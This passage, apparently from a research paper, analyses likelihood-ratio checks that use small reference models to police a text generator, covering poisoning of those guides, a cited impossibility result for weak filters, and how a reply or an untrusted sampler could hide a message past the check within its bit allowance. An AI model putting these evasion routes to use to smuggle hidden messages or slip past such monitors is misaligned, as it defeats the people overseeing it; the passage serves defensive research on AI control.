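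These experiments tested models that write text, but the idea should also work well for reference models, which score it. A developer could train five guides on separate fifths of the approved text and use the median of their likelihoods in VALID's test. An attacker who tampers with two of the fifths cannot push the median above the highest likelihood among the three clean guides. The ceiling still holds because its proof works for any non-negative score that doesn't depend on the prompt. The median likelihoods of all texts on a forbidden subject also add up to at most the sum of the three clean guides' totals for that subject, which is useful when all three totals are small.

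Running five guides would add little delay, because each is tiny compared with the generator. Splitting the training data among them would be a bigger drawback, because guides trained on less text needed a higher threshold per token in the PRISM experiments. Using the lowest of the five likelihoods would protect against tampering with up to four of the five parts of the data. But an attacker who corrupted just one part could then block good answers by making them improbable under that guide. None of this helps if all five guides start from the same corrupted pretrained model.

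### Hidden meaning and weaker filters

A reference model is usually much weaker than the generator it checks, and there are theoretical reasons to distrust weak checkers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that read a model's prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. These prompts hide the harmful request in ordinary-looking text, and finding it takes more computation than the filter has available.

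Making the filter as powerful as the model is unattractive. Ball and colleagues point out that one could then use the filter in place of the model, and would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

They also prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Both proofs show that such models can exist, but not that current models behave this way. Ball and colleagues admit that their constructed models may seem contrived, but reply that supposedly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks.

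A filter fails when it is too weak to find a harmful request hidden in the prompt. A reference model with the same weakness can still help block the harmful reply, because it is unlikely to give that reply a high probability. If the generator decodes the request and answers in plain words, the ratio of the generator's probability for the answer to the reference model's is high, and the check rejects the answer.

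Hidden meaning in the answer is harder to stop, though a ratio test can use the generator's probabilities, while the filters in the proof read only the prompt and the answer. Suppose a reply hides a particular 40-bit message, which would occur by chance in one ordinary text out of $2^{40}$. If the system stays within a total of 20 bits of the reference, it can send that message with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, even if nobody else knows the code. VALID's allowance at $k=2$ is 200 bits for a 100-token reply, so it would not prevent the system from sending the message.

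The argument also requires that the text was sampled from the reported probabilities. If the developer's own software samples each token, the generator can't favour a message without changing the probabilities it outputs. If an untrusted provider does the sampling, it can choose tokens that carry the message and report ordinary probabilities for them.

Some harmful outputs contain no code. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Each sentence could be typical of business plans, so a reference trained on them would give the text a normal likelihood and the check would accept it. A more capable reference might connect the plan with its consequences, but likelihood measures how typical a text is, and plans like this one may be quite typical.
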